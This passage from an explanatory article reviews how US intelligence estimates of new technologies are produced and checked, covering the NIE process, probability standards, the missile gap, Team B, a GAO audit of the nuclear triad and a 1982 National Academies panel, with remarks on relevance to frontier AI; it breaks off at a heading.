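# Independent reviews of government intelligence assessments on new technologies, and whether they could cover frontier AI

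## How technology estimates are made and who can review them

An intelligence estimate is an official judgement about something a government cannot fully know, such as how many missiles a rival has or whether it could build a nuclear weapon within ten years. Governments have used secret estimates to justify arms programmes, export controls and wars. Because the evidence is secret, few people can check the estimates. Legislatures, auditors, commissions and groups of scientists with security clearances have occasionally reviewed one, often after it had caused trouble, to judge whether the analysts had good grounds for it. These reviews have become newly relevant since 2026, when classified US assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) began to drive policy.

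### From request to key judgements

The most formal US intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts, runs the process for the director of national intelligence, who heads the country's 18 intelligence agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior civilian or military official or the chair of a congressional committee can request an estimate, and the NIC can also start one itself. A national intelligence officer, one of the NIC's specialists, then writes the terms of reference, which define the questions, divide up the drafting and set a timetable.

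A badly framed question at this early stage can spoil the rest of the estimate. Paul Pillar, who held the Near East post when the agencies wrote an estimate on Iraq, told UPI (2006) that the heads of the agencies might themselves join the discussion of the terms when the subject was controversial.

One or more analysts write the draft and the National Intelligence Council criticises it. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line and attach a level of confidence to each main judgement, according to *Iran* (2007), the published part of the council's estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The CIA's clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on sources it has recalled or seriously doubts. Finally, the agency heads meet as the National Intelligence Board and approve the text.

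Drafting an estimate consists largely of compiling old judgements and arguing over the differences, rather than doing new research. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a 2004 review by Richard Kerr and other senior intelligence officials, who found that the drafters are usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the estimate draws on. John McLaughlin, who had been in charge of the process as deputy director of central intelligence, complained that the negotiation waters judgements down. A reviewer who reads only the finished estimate may therefore miss a mistake made in an earlier paper, or in the papers that one relied on.

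An agency that disagrees can put its dissent on record, traditionally in a footnote. In the Iran estimate, the majority thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013, and the council printed that view beside the majority's. Later reviewers can use such dissents to see which doubts people inside the system had already raised, and so which ones the majority could have taken seriously at the time.

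The public generally sees only an estimate's key judgements, which are its main conclusions. The full Iran estimate ran to roughly 140 pages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the director released a few pages of it. Only the president and the director can declassify an estimate, and by 2008 the director, Michael McConnell, opposed publishing even the key judgements. Outsiders can test the logic of an unclassified summary but not the sources, because the summary leaves them out.

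The time an estimate takes varies widely. The agencies finished the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons in under three weeks but spent 17 months on the one on Iran. When time is short, they may instead produce an Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA), a joint paper by several agencies that is usually quicker and less formal. The best-known example is the December 2016 assessment of Russian interference in that year's US election. CIA analysts who reviewed it in 2025 criticised "a highly compressed timeline" and "excessive involvement of agency heads", New India Abroad reported.

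Some officials say the joint process has weakened recently. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Reuters reported that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and that the council's output had slowed. NDTV ran the story as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and an official in the director's office said output was close to its historical trend. *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, a version of the story on Drudge Retort, adds that the CIA has recently resumed co-authoring some assessments. If the critics are right, more of the analysis that reaches decision-makers comes from a single agency, without the recorded dissents that a later review could start from.

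### Probability, confidence and the analytic standards

Every estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty, which readers often confuse. Probability is how likely an event is, such as a missile flying this year, and confidence is how strong the evidence for that probability is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. An analyst with a single rumour about a rival's engine test might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence. One more good source could change the analyst's figure a lot but would hardly change the figure for the coin.

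Intelligence Community Directive 203 grew out of the reviews of the Iraq estimate. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use terms from one of two parallel sets, in which each term corresponds to a range of percentages.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
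| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive gives no such numbers for confidence, and it doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence either, though the Iran estimate did. High confidence generally meant that the information was good or that the question allowed a solid answer. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence meant that the information was doubtful or too fragmentary, or that the analysts had serious worries about the sources.

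Since 2015, a rule has barred analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The Iran estimate illustrates the problem. In it, the agencies judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be capable of producing enough enriched uranium for a weapon in 2010–2015. A hurried reader can easily, and wrongly, treat the two hedges as one or multiply them together.

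The scale helps a reviewer only if analysts used it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote or edited thousands of assessments claims that only a tiny percentage of them followed the directive's framework, and that people simply wrote "likely". This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that "likely" in an old file may not always mean 55 to 80 percent.

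The probability scale belongs to a larger set of rules. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Under these an analyst has to:

- describe how good the sources are;
- explain the uncertainty in the main judgements;
- keep information apart from assumptions and conclusions;
- assess plausible alternative explanations;
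- deal with what the customer needs to know, and the implications;
- argue clearly and logically;
- explain any change from earlier judgements;
- make the most accurate judgement that the information allows;
- use charts or images where they help.

The third of these is probably the most useful for technology. It requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if that assumption were false.

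ODNI keeps a group of graders who apply these standards to a random sample of products each year and report to Congress. Kevin Riehle, who once managed counterintelligence analysis at the Pentagon, describes the method in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025). Two graders separately mark a product from 0 to 3 on each standard, then agree on a common mark, which a third grader reviews. They leave out the standard on accuracy because accuracy is so hard to determine, which means a product can get top marks even if it is wrong.

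Other researchers also have doubts about the marks. Riehle cites one who fears that a tired grader will work mechanically, and a group who found that ratings vary widely unless the graders have trained together. Riehle himself revived a grading programme for counterintelligence analysts, but it declined soon after he left the post.

### What makes technology hard

An estimate of a technology usually covers whether it is physically possible and with what materials and skills, whether the rival has built it, and whether the rival means to build or use it. These questions call for different evidence. A physicist with no access to secrets can often answer the first. Finding out what the rival has built takes satellites, intercepted messages or human sources. The rival's leaders may not have decided what they intend to do, in which case there is no decision for spies to discover.

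The Iran estimate carefully separated capability from intention. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had the scientific and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, if it chose to, and that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003. They did not know whether it currently intended to develop such weapons, and they warned that a ten-year horizon suits estimates of capability better than estimates of intention. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted that many observers nevertheless concluded from the 2003 halt that Iran no longer had any weapons intentions.

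The agencies' definition of "nuclear weapons program" made things worse. It covered weapon design and covert work on uranium, but a footnote excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment. The diplomat Dennis Ross objected, in remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that turning fissile material into a weapon is neither especially difficult nor expensive compared with producing the material. On that view, the agencies had given the most prominence to the easier part of the problem. Ross's objection was about which part of the technology mattered, not what the spies had found, so more secret reporting could not resolve it.

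The people best able to settle a technical question often work outside government, in universities and companies. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section allows the council to hire outside experts to help with particular assessments, but Kerr and his colleagues found in 2004 that estimates included little informed outside opinion. Secrecy makes this hard to fix, because specialists without clearances can't see the evidence and cleared analysts can't freely ask them about it.

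NIEs assess foreign developments without comparing them with US capabilities, so even a sound estimate of a rival's weapons can mislead readers who do not know what the United States has. Experts on the rival's technology cannot fill this gap. In late 1990, intelligence assessments, though not an NIE, indicated that a war against Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely on that basis, but the ground war ended in days. A former staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that nobody had told the committee about American capabilities, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft.

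### Who reviews, and what they may see

Reviewers differ in who picks them and in which files they may open.

Party leaders in Congress choose the members of the House and Senate intelligence committees, which routinely receive NIEs. The committees don't always get the raw reporting behind them. In 2010 James Clapper, then the nominee for director of national intelligence, had to give an assurance that the committees would get it for a new Iran estimate. Two people told Reuters that the director's office briefly withheld intelligence reports from lawmakers after the US intervention in Iran in June 2025, and did so again in January 2026.

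The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, is led by a comptroller general, whom the president appoints to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent. Its auditors have a legal right to federal agencies' records, though the intelligence agencies dispute how far that right extends to their own records.

An inspector general works inside an agency or department and also reports to Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence community as a whole, and the Senate confirms them. They have direct access to files and staff, but the agency's head can stop an inquiry on national security grounds and must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees.

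Congress creates a statutory commission by passing a law that sets who names the members (commonly the party leaders) and what the commission may demand to see. Presidents also appoint commissions. George W. Bush used an executive order to set up the one led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which examined the Iraq estimate.

A panel of scientists generally starts with a request from an agency or Congress. A body such as the National Academies, a private institution with a congressional charter, selects the members. Members with clearances may read secret material, but in practice they depend on the agencies to provide it.

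The president has a reviewer, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members come from outside the intelligence agencies. Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, reported that the board reviewed hundreds of CIA products from the past decade. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, retracted or ordered substantial revisions to 19 of them, saying they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. The CIA published three of the 19, on subjects such as women in violent extremism and contraception during the pandemic. A former senior intelligence officer read those three and found no failure of tradecraft, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The other 16 are still secret, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute for the whole batch, which is a good reason to consider who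 appointed a reviewer when weighing its findings.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

Some reviewers check whether the evidence available at the time supported the judgement (a process review), while others compare the judgement with what turned out to be true (an outcome review).

Judging an assessment by its outcome can give the opposite result from judging it by the process behind it. Suppose an analyst has satellite pictures of a test stand, two independent human sources and a record of successful engine trials, and judges it "very likely" that a rival will fly a new missile within the year. The engine then explodes and nothing flies. A colleague who covers another country repeats a boast from a state newspaper and calls a launch "almost certain", and that missile goes up on schedule. The colleague did better by outcome, even though the first analyst followed a much sounder process.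 The first analyst may also have judged the odds correctly. If "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, 5 to 20 percent of such forecasts should fail. A single miss is therefore very weak evidence about skill, and outcome reviews need to cover many judgements to separate skill from luck.

Even with many forecasts, a count of the correct ones can overstate accuracy. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It classed 25 as proved correct, eight as "not yet proved incorrect" and three, all on China, as wrong. But Riehle recounts that the evaluators admitted the committee had sometimes worded its assessments so equivocally that it left itself a wide margin of error. A count of written forecasts also leaves out events that nobody forecast, such as the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, both of which the committee missed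 completely.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) is a process review and has the opposite limitation. Ratcliffe asked for an examination of procedures and tradecraft. The reviewers found procedural faults but still called the overall assessment "defensible", according to The Japan Times (2025). "Defensible" means that reasonable analysts could have reached the judgement on that evidence, which does not establish whether they were right about what Vladimir Putin wanted.

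Hindsight bias makes the process reviewer's job harder, because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Someone who knows that the engine exploded will find the one worrying report in the file and wonder how anybody missed it, forgetting the forty reassuring reports on top of it. Post-mortems add to the distortion because they seldom follow successes, so careless reasoning that happened to come out right tends to go unexamined.

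A reviewer can counter this. The Iran estimate gives 31 October 2007 as the cut-off date for its evidence, and a fair process review would set aside everything that arrived later. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, selects papers for grading at random, so that notorious failures don't dominate the sample, and gives them to analysts from a different division. Those graders have no stake in the paper, but they may also know little about its subject. This is a problem for papers on technology, because the graders can check whether the author stated an assumption about an engine's thrust but can't tell whether the figure is plausible.

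## Soviet missiles: the missile gap, Team B and the 1993 audit

Between the late 1950s and the end of the Cold War, US estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were far too high, then too low, then too high again. US intelligence agencies wrote about these forces every year, so reviewers could compare a long run of forecasts with the weapons the Soviet Union later built. Few other technologies have as good a record of how estimates go wrong and what happens when outsiders try to correct them.

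### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket that doubled as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next month a commission appointed by President Eisenhower finished a secret study, the Gaither Report, and its contents were soon debated publicly. By 1959 and 1960 many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a dangerous and growing Soviet lead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

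Analysts had very little to count because the CIA flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union only occasionally, and the flights could not cover the whole country. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts how Air Force analysts insisted that large numbers of missiles might be in the areas nobody had photographed. Photographs showing no missiles could not refute them while other areas remained unseen. Analysts also argued about how much floor space a Soviet factory needed for each missile. One of the papers behind the estimates, cited in the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), was titled "Soviet ICBM Production Under Certain Assumptions".

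In November 1959 Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 50 ICBMs by mid-1960, about 250 by mid-1961 and 800 by mid-1963, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. He expected 185 of the 250 to be on launchers.

The question was settled by satellites, which began returning film in August 1960 and could photograph the regions that the U-2s had missed. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, so Walsh's forecast for that summer had been at least seven times too high. Even the new estimate was too high, since the Soviet Union had only a few launch pads for its first ICBM.

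By then the gap had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. Two weeks into the new administration, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, briefed reporters, and the *New York Times* reported that a Pentagon study had found no evidence of a gap. According to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy read the headline and telephoned McNamara in a fury. A Republican paper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* was milder, saying that honest experts can produce wildly different estimates of an enemy's missiles.

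McNamara was harsher in private. On a White House tape transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he told Kennedy that the gap was a "myth" and blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". His explanation and *Time*'s are compatible. The evidence was thin enough for honest people to disagree, but the Air Force, which stood to operate the American missiles bought in response, consistently chose high estimates when it was unsure.

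The forecasts helped to justify a large American build-up, and correcting them did not reverse it. In a 1967 speech quoted in Weapons and Warfare, McNamara conceded that the Soviet Union had only a small stock of ICBMs when he took office. But it had the technology and factories to build many more, and American officials did not know whether it would, so the United States produced Minuteman missiles for silos and Polaris missiles for submarines. McNamara did not call the decision unjustified, but said it was "necessitated by a lack of accurate information". By this account, the United States had first built missiles because of what it forecast the Soviet Union would have, and later because of what it feared the Soviet Union could have, which a satellite count could not settle.

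### Why outsiders got a turn

The agencies then made the opposite mistake. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, described it in a separate statement included in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). As the Soviet build-up began, the estimators judged that Moscow would not try to match the number of American missiles. When Moscow came close to that number, they thought it unlikely to go much beyond it. When Moscow went well beyond it, they judged that it would not seek the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Wallop criticized the longer-range forecasts and the view of Soviet aims behind them, but exempted short-range forecasts of launcher numbers, which he said could hardly help being right.

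The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, now the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, shared this complaint. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would work from the same secret data as the agencies. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, delayed the exercise by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate then in progress. Three board members, including the physicist Edward Teller, examined it and found weaknesses, and the board asked again in April 1976.

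George H. W. Bush had by then replaced Colby. His senior analysts opposed the exercise, but he checked with the White House and had approved it by 26 May, according to Military Wiki's *Team B*. Sixteen outside experts formed three panels, on the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, on Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft and on Soviet strategic objectives. Members of the advisory board, who had already decided that the estimates were too low, took an active part in choosing the experts who would check them.

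The public came to know the outsiders as Team B and their opponents as Team A. The name "Team A" is misleading because it referred to the civilian and military analysts already writing that year's National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces, who disagreed among themselves. The two sides also answered different questions, since the estimate covered the whole Soviet strategic arsenal and each outside panel covered a single topic.

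### What the panels argued

The panel on accuracy argued that Soviet missiles might be more accurate than the government's estimators thought, and the air-defence panel argued that American bombers might find it harder to get through at low altitude. The Senate committee described both panels' meetings with the government's analysts as a real exchange and said both panels had made a constructive contribution.

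The panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, caused most of the controversy. It accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American policy rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other in retaliation. Pipes's panel believed that Soviet planners rejected this idea and built their forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war.

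The choice of assumption changed how analysts interpreted a given weapon. An analyst who thinks in terms of mutual destruction would see little value in a new Soviet missile accurate enough to hit American silos, because American submarines could still destroy Soviet cities. The analyst may attribute the missile to the momentum of a design bureau. But if Soviet generals expect to fight a war and come out ahead, the missile is clearly useful for destroying American missiles in their silos. The panel also objected that the estimators looked at each weapons programme separately, and so missed any strategy that connected them.

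The panel's members had twelve weeks, and some had less, to absorb the material and write a draft. In the version of their report that the CIA has released, they concede that this "clearly was insufficient" and that the product has flaws. They dated the report 1 December 1976. The agencies issued their own estimate on 21 December, according to the archive list *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*.

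### The Senate's criticism and the case for Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the episode and published a summary of its classified report in February 1978. Its staff read the primary documents and the estimates on Soviet strategic weapons since 1959, and interviewed people on every side. This was strictly a process review, since the committee did not try to decide whose estimates of the Soviet Union were right.

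The committee endorsed the idea of outside review but criticised how it had worked in practice. The panel on Soviet objectives represented one segment of opinion, so the committee called its outcome "predetermined". Much of the panel's paper criticised old estimates, although the ground rules called for alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The CIA and its partners had made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Somebody then leaked a garbled, one-sided version to the press. One newspaper reported that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee said was false.

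Gary Hart, a Democrat, thought his colleagues' criticism was too mild. He called the competition "little more than a camouflage" for pressure to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the existing process already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department did, so military analysts had ample opportunity to argue for a bleaker view.

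Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the one-sided membership. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had missed the build-up, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. If anyone had run a similar exercise in 1962, he suggested, the right Team B would have been people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for choosing sceptics to criticise an estimate, but a weaker one for letting them write the replacement, because readers then need to know which way the writers lean and need someone of equal standing to put the other side.

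Wallop attacked the committee's method, arguing that it was "logically impossible" to judge the quality of two opposing arguments without deciding which was right, because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. That goes too far, since careful analysts can be wrong through bad luck. But he had noticed a real gap in the Senate report, which showed that the panel was lopsided but not that it was wrong. Nobody could have shown that it was wrong in 1978, because most of the forces in dispute did not yet exist.

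Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging and viewing weapons programmes in isolation still distort American assessments of rivals. This criticism is about method, so it doesn't depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union built.

### What later evidence showed

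Later evidence counts against the pessimistic view of Soviet missile accuracy. Accuracy matters because a hardened silo can survive all but a very close explosion. Engineers measure it by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres of where it lands. If half the warheads land within 200 metres of their targets, each has a 1 − 0.5^2.25, or about 79 percent, chance of destroying its silo (the exponent is (300/200)²). If half land within 400 metres, the chance falls to 32 percent. An attacker who fired one reliable warhead at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 210 intact with the more accurate missile and 680 with the less accurate one.

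US analysts considerably overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles accurate to about 220 metres until 1983, and did not deploy them until 1988. The overestimate directly affected American projections in 1978 and 1979 of how many Minuteman silos would survive an attack. If the accuracy panel led the estimators to raise their estimate of Soviet accuracy, it made that estimate worse, even though the Senate committee had praised this exchange.

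The projections supported the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, traces how the idea spread. The claim that Moscow wanted a first-strike capability was prominent in Team B's report, and the panel's conclusions influenced later official estimates of Soviet intentions. Podvig thinks that even a theoretical ability to destroy the land-based missiles would probably have brought the Soviet Union no tangible political gains, because the attack might have failed and the remaining American forces could have retaliated.

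The Senate committee denied that the 1976 estimate had been turned around, which is compatible with Podvig's account of Team B's influence because the influence came later. By February 1978 Moynihan was saying that the panel's ideas had gone "from heresy to respectability". In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agencies' forecasts since the mid-1970s had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. This long run of overestimates began just after the agencies were pressed to stop underestimating, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the error was due to Team B.

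The panel's larger claim, about what Soviet leaders wanted, is harder to check. Generals can write manuals on winning a nuclear war while political leaders try hard to avoid one, and the weapons look the same whether the leaders hope to win such a war or avoid it. The panel probably helped most on this question by making the estimators state their own assumptions.

The committee wanted estimates to show their assumptions and reasoning, print disagreements openly and point out changes from earlier judgements. Current analytic standards or practice reflect all three recommendations. The committee also asked for closer supervision and for outside panels with a broad range of views. President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, so it never ran another such exercise for him. In 1979 the national intelligence officers became members of the new National Intelligence Council, which partly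 met the committee's wish for a collegial body. Congress turned to outside reviewers again when it disputed a missile estimate in 1995.

### GAO audits the threat

Auditors provided the evidence about Soviet air defence, the remaining panel's subject. In April 1990 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) to assess plans to modernise the American "triad" of bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines. The programmes were estimated to cost $350 billion over their lifetime. GAO delivered eight classified reports in September 1992. Eleanor Chelimsky, who headed the division that did the work, presented the main results at a public Senate hearing in June 1993 (Chelimsky 1993, *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*).

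Chelimsky's staff took the Defense Department's conclusions about the Soviet threat and about each weapon's cost and performance, then looked for evidence to support them. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), they reviewed about 250 technical reports, 43 of them on the Soviet threat, and held more than 200 interviews, including at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. A 14-member board of outside experts advised them. The staff compared every weapon on the same seven measures, such as survivability, reliability and communications, and counted costs over 30 years. Chelimsky said that the Pentagon had made no such comparison of its strategic forces for at least three decades.

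GAO's baseline for air defence was an October 1981 study by the Air Force and the defense secretary's office, which had used forecasts of growing Soviet defences to justify two new bombers, the B-1B and the stealthy B-2. GAO compared the intelligence projections behind the study with later data and found that the expected growth had not happened. The defences were also less effective than the Defense Department had claimed. Chelimsky told the senators that the shortfall was visible well before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the Soviet collapse cannot explain it.

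Senator John Glenn, who chaired the hearing, asked GAO whether Team B's air-defence projections matched those the Pentagon had used. Chelimsky (1993), in *Triad Hearing Follow-up*, replied that her staff had not consulted Team B or any other source from before the case for the bombers was made. The audit undermines the general picture of rapidly improving Soviet defences, but it does not test Team B's own forecasts.

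GAO analyzed the threat to the silos using assumptions that favored the pessimists. It used the Defense Department's method of calculation and intelligence data on the most lethal Soviet missiles. It assumed that Soviet warheads would explode at the most damaging height, that no warhead's blast would destroy a later one, and that the United States would fire none of its missiles before the Soviet warheads landed. Even so, GAO calculated that more American missiles would survive than advocates of the "window" had claimed. The advocates had also left out the submarines and bombers, which would have retaliated, and the early-warning systems, which would have allowed a quick response.

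The public testimony set widely held beliefs beside the evidence, and some of them held up.

| Belief | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Soviet air defences had grown dramatically | High growth did not occur |
| Land-based missiles were highly vulnerable in their silos | The claim relied on worst-case figures and other doubtful assumptions |
| A breakthrough might expose submerged submarines | No current or foreseeable technology would reliably locate even one |
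| Submarine missiles were too inaccurate for the hardest targets | Tests showed that the Trident D-5 could destroy them |
| Soviet missile defences could not stop US land-based missiles | The data supported this |
| Slow, easily detected bombers were stabilising | The data supported this |

Officials had made similar mistakes about American weapons, overstating what proposed ones would do and understating what existing ones could do. For example, the Air Force reported that it had made the B-1B harder to see on radar, but it gave only the head-on measurement, and the aircraft looked far larger from the side and rear. The supposed obsolescence of the old B-52 was an argument for both new bombers, but its airframe had about half its life left. Glenn observed that the errors all favoured buying more weapons.

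### The Pentagon's reply

The Defense Department partly accepted some findings and rejected others. On the air-defence threat, it answered that old intelligence projections always differ from newer ones. Chelimsky agreed that forecasters make errors, but said they should overstate a threat in some cases and understate it in others. The department, she said, had rarely if ever understated the threat and in most cases had greatly overstated it.

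Her argument rules out random error but doesn't prove bad faith. Many forecasts can miss in the same direction because they share one wrong assumption, for instance that the Soviet military budget would keep growing at its earlier pace. A reviewer would have to read the analysts' working papers to tell a shared assumption from pressure to exaggerate.

William Perry, the deputy defense secretary, called GAO's work objective and careful, and agreed with five of the six findings presented at the hearing. But he defended stealth, saying that Soviet defences remained dangerous to ordinary aircraft even though they had grown more slowly than expected. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117 stealth fighters attacked Baghdad, whose defences included older Soviet equipment, without losing an aircraft, while conventional aircraft on easier missions suffered losses. This counters the claim that nobody needed stealth,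 but it does not show that the growth forecast on which the Air Force had based its case in 1981 was right.

Perry also disputed GAO's use of cost per arriving warhead, which divides a weapon's lifetime cost by the number of its warheads likely to reach their targets. GAO had calculated that the B-2 would cost two and a half to five times as much by this measure as the Trident D-5 and its submarines. Perry replied that nuclear forces exist to deter an attack, and that no such ratio measures deterrence. In written answers he added that the time to compare costs was before the purchase. He estimated that a fleet of 132 B-2s, as planned in the early 1980s, would have cost about $19 million per warhead, against $27 million for Trident, but he counted all the warheads bought rather than those likely to arrive. Chelimsky answered the more general criticism by pointing out that GAO had never treated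 cost-effectiveness as the only test.

The dispute over data was more serious. Chelimsky told the senators that her study's main limitation was its dependence on the department it was auditing. The Pentagon never released its figures on the reliability of the warhead for the Peacekeeper, its newest land-based missile, even after the comptroller general sent Defense Secretary Dick Cheney a formal demand. The Air Force supplied a 30-year cost for the Minuteman III that left out the last ten years. Somebody also gave the auditors false figures for the B-1B's visibility on radar, which they discovered only because they accidentally received a memo listing the figures meant for GAO beside the real ones. When the auditors could not verify a figure, they used the department's and recorded the uncertainty. But Chelimsky said they had seen everything they needed on submarine detection, including intelligence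 too sensitive to write about.

Before the hearing, President George H. W. Bush had made many of the cuts that GAO's drafts pointed towards. He cancelled a small mobile ICBM and a plan to put Peacekeepers on trains, retired the Minuteman II, and reduced the planned B-2 fleet from 75 to 20 and an order for advanced cruise missiles from 1,000 to 520. Chelimsky said only that these decisions "mirrored" some of GAO's recommendations. The Defense Department attributed the cuts to changes in the world, and the end of the Cold War would be enough to explain most of them.

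GAO also had limited effect on the Pentagon's methods. Chelimsky asked Congress to consider setting aside hearing time each year for the Pentagon to present its evaluations, and to order regular comparisons of weapons across the triad. Perry promised to use GAO's analysis in the review of American forces then under way, but said the review would not emphasize cost-effectiveness as much. Chelimsky wrote to Glenn in August that she would hold back her enthusiasm until she saw strong Pentagon studies based on valid data.

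## Scientific secrecy and encryption: two National Academies reviews of classified evidence

The estimates of Soviet forces mostly affected what the US government bought for itself, because only governments build ballistic missiles. Officials have also used secret evidence to argue for restrictions on civilians publishing scientific research, selling encryption abroad and, in 2026, exporting AI models. Committees of the National Academies examined the case for controlling scientific communication in 1982 and encryption in 1996. Both times, outsiders with security clearances saw some of the secret evidence.

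### The claim about open science

By early 1982 senior officials were warning in public that American openness was helping to arm the Soviet Union. The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) quotes several of them. Frank Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary, wrote that the Soviets exploited scientific exchanges as part of a centrally directed effort to gather military technology. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's collectors to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said the weaknesses they exploited included academics' dislike of regulation. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists open literature, student exchanges and conferences among the legal channels the Soviets used.

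Officials were already extending controls from hardware and blueprints to research. They told university researchers on Pentagon microelectronics contracts that export rules covered their results, and they asked universities to help enforce limits on foreign students' movements. In August 1982, defense officials worried about the Soviet and East European visitors at an optics conference in San Diego. They warned speakers, many of them only days beforehand, that unclassified talks might violate export rules or their contracts. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

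### Clearing part of a panel

Talks between the Academy and the Defense Department in March 1982 led to a panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University. The department helped pay for the study. Twelve of the 19 members worked at universities or had led them, and universities stood to lose from new controls. The others were mostly executives and former officials, including William Perry, who later responded for the Pentagon to GAO's audit of the nuclear triad.

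The government cleared the members who lacked clearances, and the whole panel then had three secret-level briefings. Six members who held the highest clearance formed a subpanel to review more sensitive evidence. One had been director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and another had been comptroller general. The six set their own agenda and met intelligence officials on 5 May and 21 June. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) is the unclassified version of their findings. The Academy kept the classified original, which later reviewers with clearances could compare with the published version, but everyone else had to trust the six on the facts.

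The National Academy of Sciences panel divided the leakage problem into four steps: an adversary tries to get information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology and becomes militarily stronger as a result. US agencies knew a good deal about the attempts. They had documented some serious losses, none of which involved open scientific communication. They knew less about how well the Soviet military absorbed what it got, and had only fragmentary evidence on whether its weapons improved. To prove damage, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory into a particular Soviet weapon, and do this often enough to generalise.

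### What the panel found

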